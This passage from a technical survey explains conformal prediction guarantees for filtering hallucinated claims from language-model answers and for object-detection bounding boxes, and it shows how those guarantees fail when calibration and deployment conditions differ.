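| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% | 51% | 43% | 96% |

The guarantee counts an empty answer as correct. At the 95% target, 83% of the answers to Google queries were empty and 15% were fully supported, so about 98% counted as correct and the method met its target. But 11% of the non-empty answers contained an unsupported claim.

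The small calibration set is one reason for the heavy losses. With 30 calibration answers, a 95% target uses the highest value, so a single confident false claim determines how much the method deletes. The score multiplies a passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim. It is also weak, because a claim with the wrong year can match a passage almost as well as the same claim with the right year.

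Better evidence may reduce the losses. With Llama 3.1 8B, 39% of answers to questions that need several facts were kept at the 95% target, compared with 21% with ordinary retrieval in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Rehman and Yeh wrote both papers but didn't design them as a direct comparison.

A larger scoring model doesn't necessarily help. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small entailment model matched or beat language models at scoring claims in biographies. By the paper's estimates, the entailment model needs about a thirtieth of the computation that gpt-oss-20b needs for the same amount of text.

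Deleting a claim can also leave the remaining ones without support, for example when a later step in a proof depends on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids deletion by sampling whole answers from a calibrated high-confidence region. It reports that this gives more useful answers than deleting claims does, especially when claims depend on one another.

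### Guarantees for bounding boxes

For a self-driving car, missing a pedestrian is usually worse than detecting one that isn't there. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) limits three risks in turn. It sets the confidence threshold low enough that the system rarely keeps too few boxes, enlarges the boxes to cover the objects, and gives each box a set of possible classes instead of one.

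The enlargement works like the threshold for claims. Suppose the software measures how many pixels it would have to add to every side of each of 99 calibration boxes to cover the real object. If the 95th-lowest value is 12, a new box enlarged by 12 pixels on every side will cover its object at least 95% of the time.

In one configuration, the measured risks were 1.9% for too few boxes and 4.6% each for position and class, with a combined risk of 8.6%. The system kept an average of 26 boxes per image and 17 possible classes per box. Measuring position errors by pixels instead reduced the number of classes per box to 13, which is still too many for most uses.

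None of these limits applies to invented objects, and a lower confidence threshold lets in more of them. The calculation from conformal factuality could provide such a limit. For example, a user could run the object detector on 99 images known to contain no tractor, record the highest "tractor" confidence in each, and use the 95th-lowest value as the threshold. At most 5% of new tractor-free images from the same source would then get a false tractor box, though the threshold might also remove many real tractors.

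The methods therefore make quite different promises.

| Method | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal p-value, for one score or several | Correct answers flagged by mistake | Share of hallucinations caught |
| Conformal factuality | Answers that still contain a false claim | Whether any claims are left |
| Conformal object detection | Missing boxes, poor positions and wrong classes | Invented objects |

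### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All these guarantees require exchangeability, which means that the new case and the calibration cases could swap places without changing any probabilities. In practice, both must come from the same mixture of questions or images and pass through the same system.

Even then, the guarantee holds only on average. If 90% of questions are easy and the method succeeds on 95% of them, it can fail on more than half of the rest and still reach 90% overall. The hard questions are likely to be about obscure people or rare diseases, where models fabricate most. They are also hard for people to label, so a calibration set may contain few of them. A vision detector has the same problem with a kind of vehicle that is missing from its calibration images.

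Small technical changes can also break the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) calibrated eight small models to select a set of multiple-choice options that should include the right one 90% of the time, then changed only the temperature or the quantisation (the precision of the stored weights). For one setting on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, the selected options included the right one 90% of the time when the model was calibrated under that same setting. When it was calibrated under other settings, they did so only 64% of the time on average, and 51% in the worst case.

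Lowering the temperature can cause this. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the second is right, and the calibrated rule keeps every option above 0.2. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which gives 0.84 and 0.16, so the rule drops the right option.

Chen and colleagues found similar failures in conformal factuality. When they calibrated on claims by GPT-4 and filtered answers by a Qwen model, factuality could fall below the target, especially on mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough such false claims to the calibration set brought factuality back to the target but left many more answers empty. When these false claims made up a quarter of the test claims but only a tenth of the calibration claims, factuality stayed far below the target.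 The remedy therefore requires a good estimate of how many such errors will occur.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) proves, for a simplified class of models, that any fixed confidence threshold fails where the training data contain strong but misleading correlations. For example, if nearly everyone with a certain surname in the data is French, the model may be as confident that a stranger with that name is French as it is about the people in the data. Calibrating on examples that include such confident errors can raise the threshold, but the method will then also delete true claims made with the same confidence.

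Some shifts are manageable if their form is known. If medical questions make up 10% of the calibration set but 40% of real use, a weighted calculation can count each medical question more heavily. This requires knowing the new mixture and having enough medical examples in the calibration set to represent it.

Doula and Mühlhäuser propose handling changes in setting by calibrating separately under every expected setting and using the most cautious threshold. This preserves the guarantee for each of those settings, but the sets of options can become larger and less useful. A second version estimates from the model's output which settings are plausible. It can be even more cautious, because that estimate uses up part of the permitted error.

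Another option is to withhold the guarantee from unfamiliar cases. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a system that translates written instructions into formal logic, computes a conformal p-value for each instruction and sets aside instructions that look unlike its calibration data. The p-value limits how many ordinary instructions it sets aside, but no test based on a finite sample can detect every shift.
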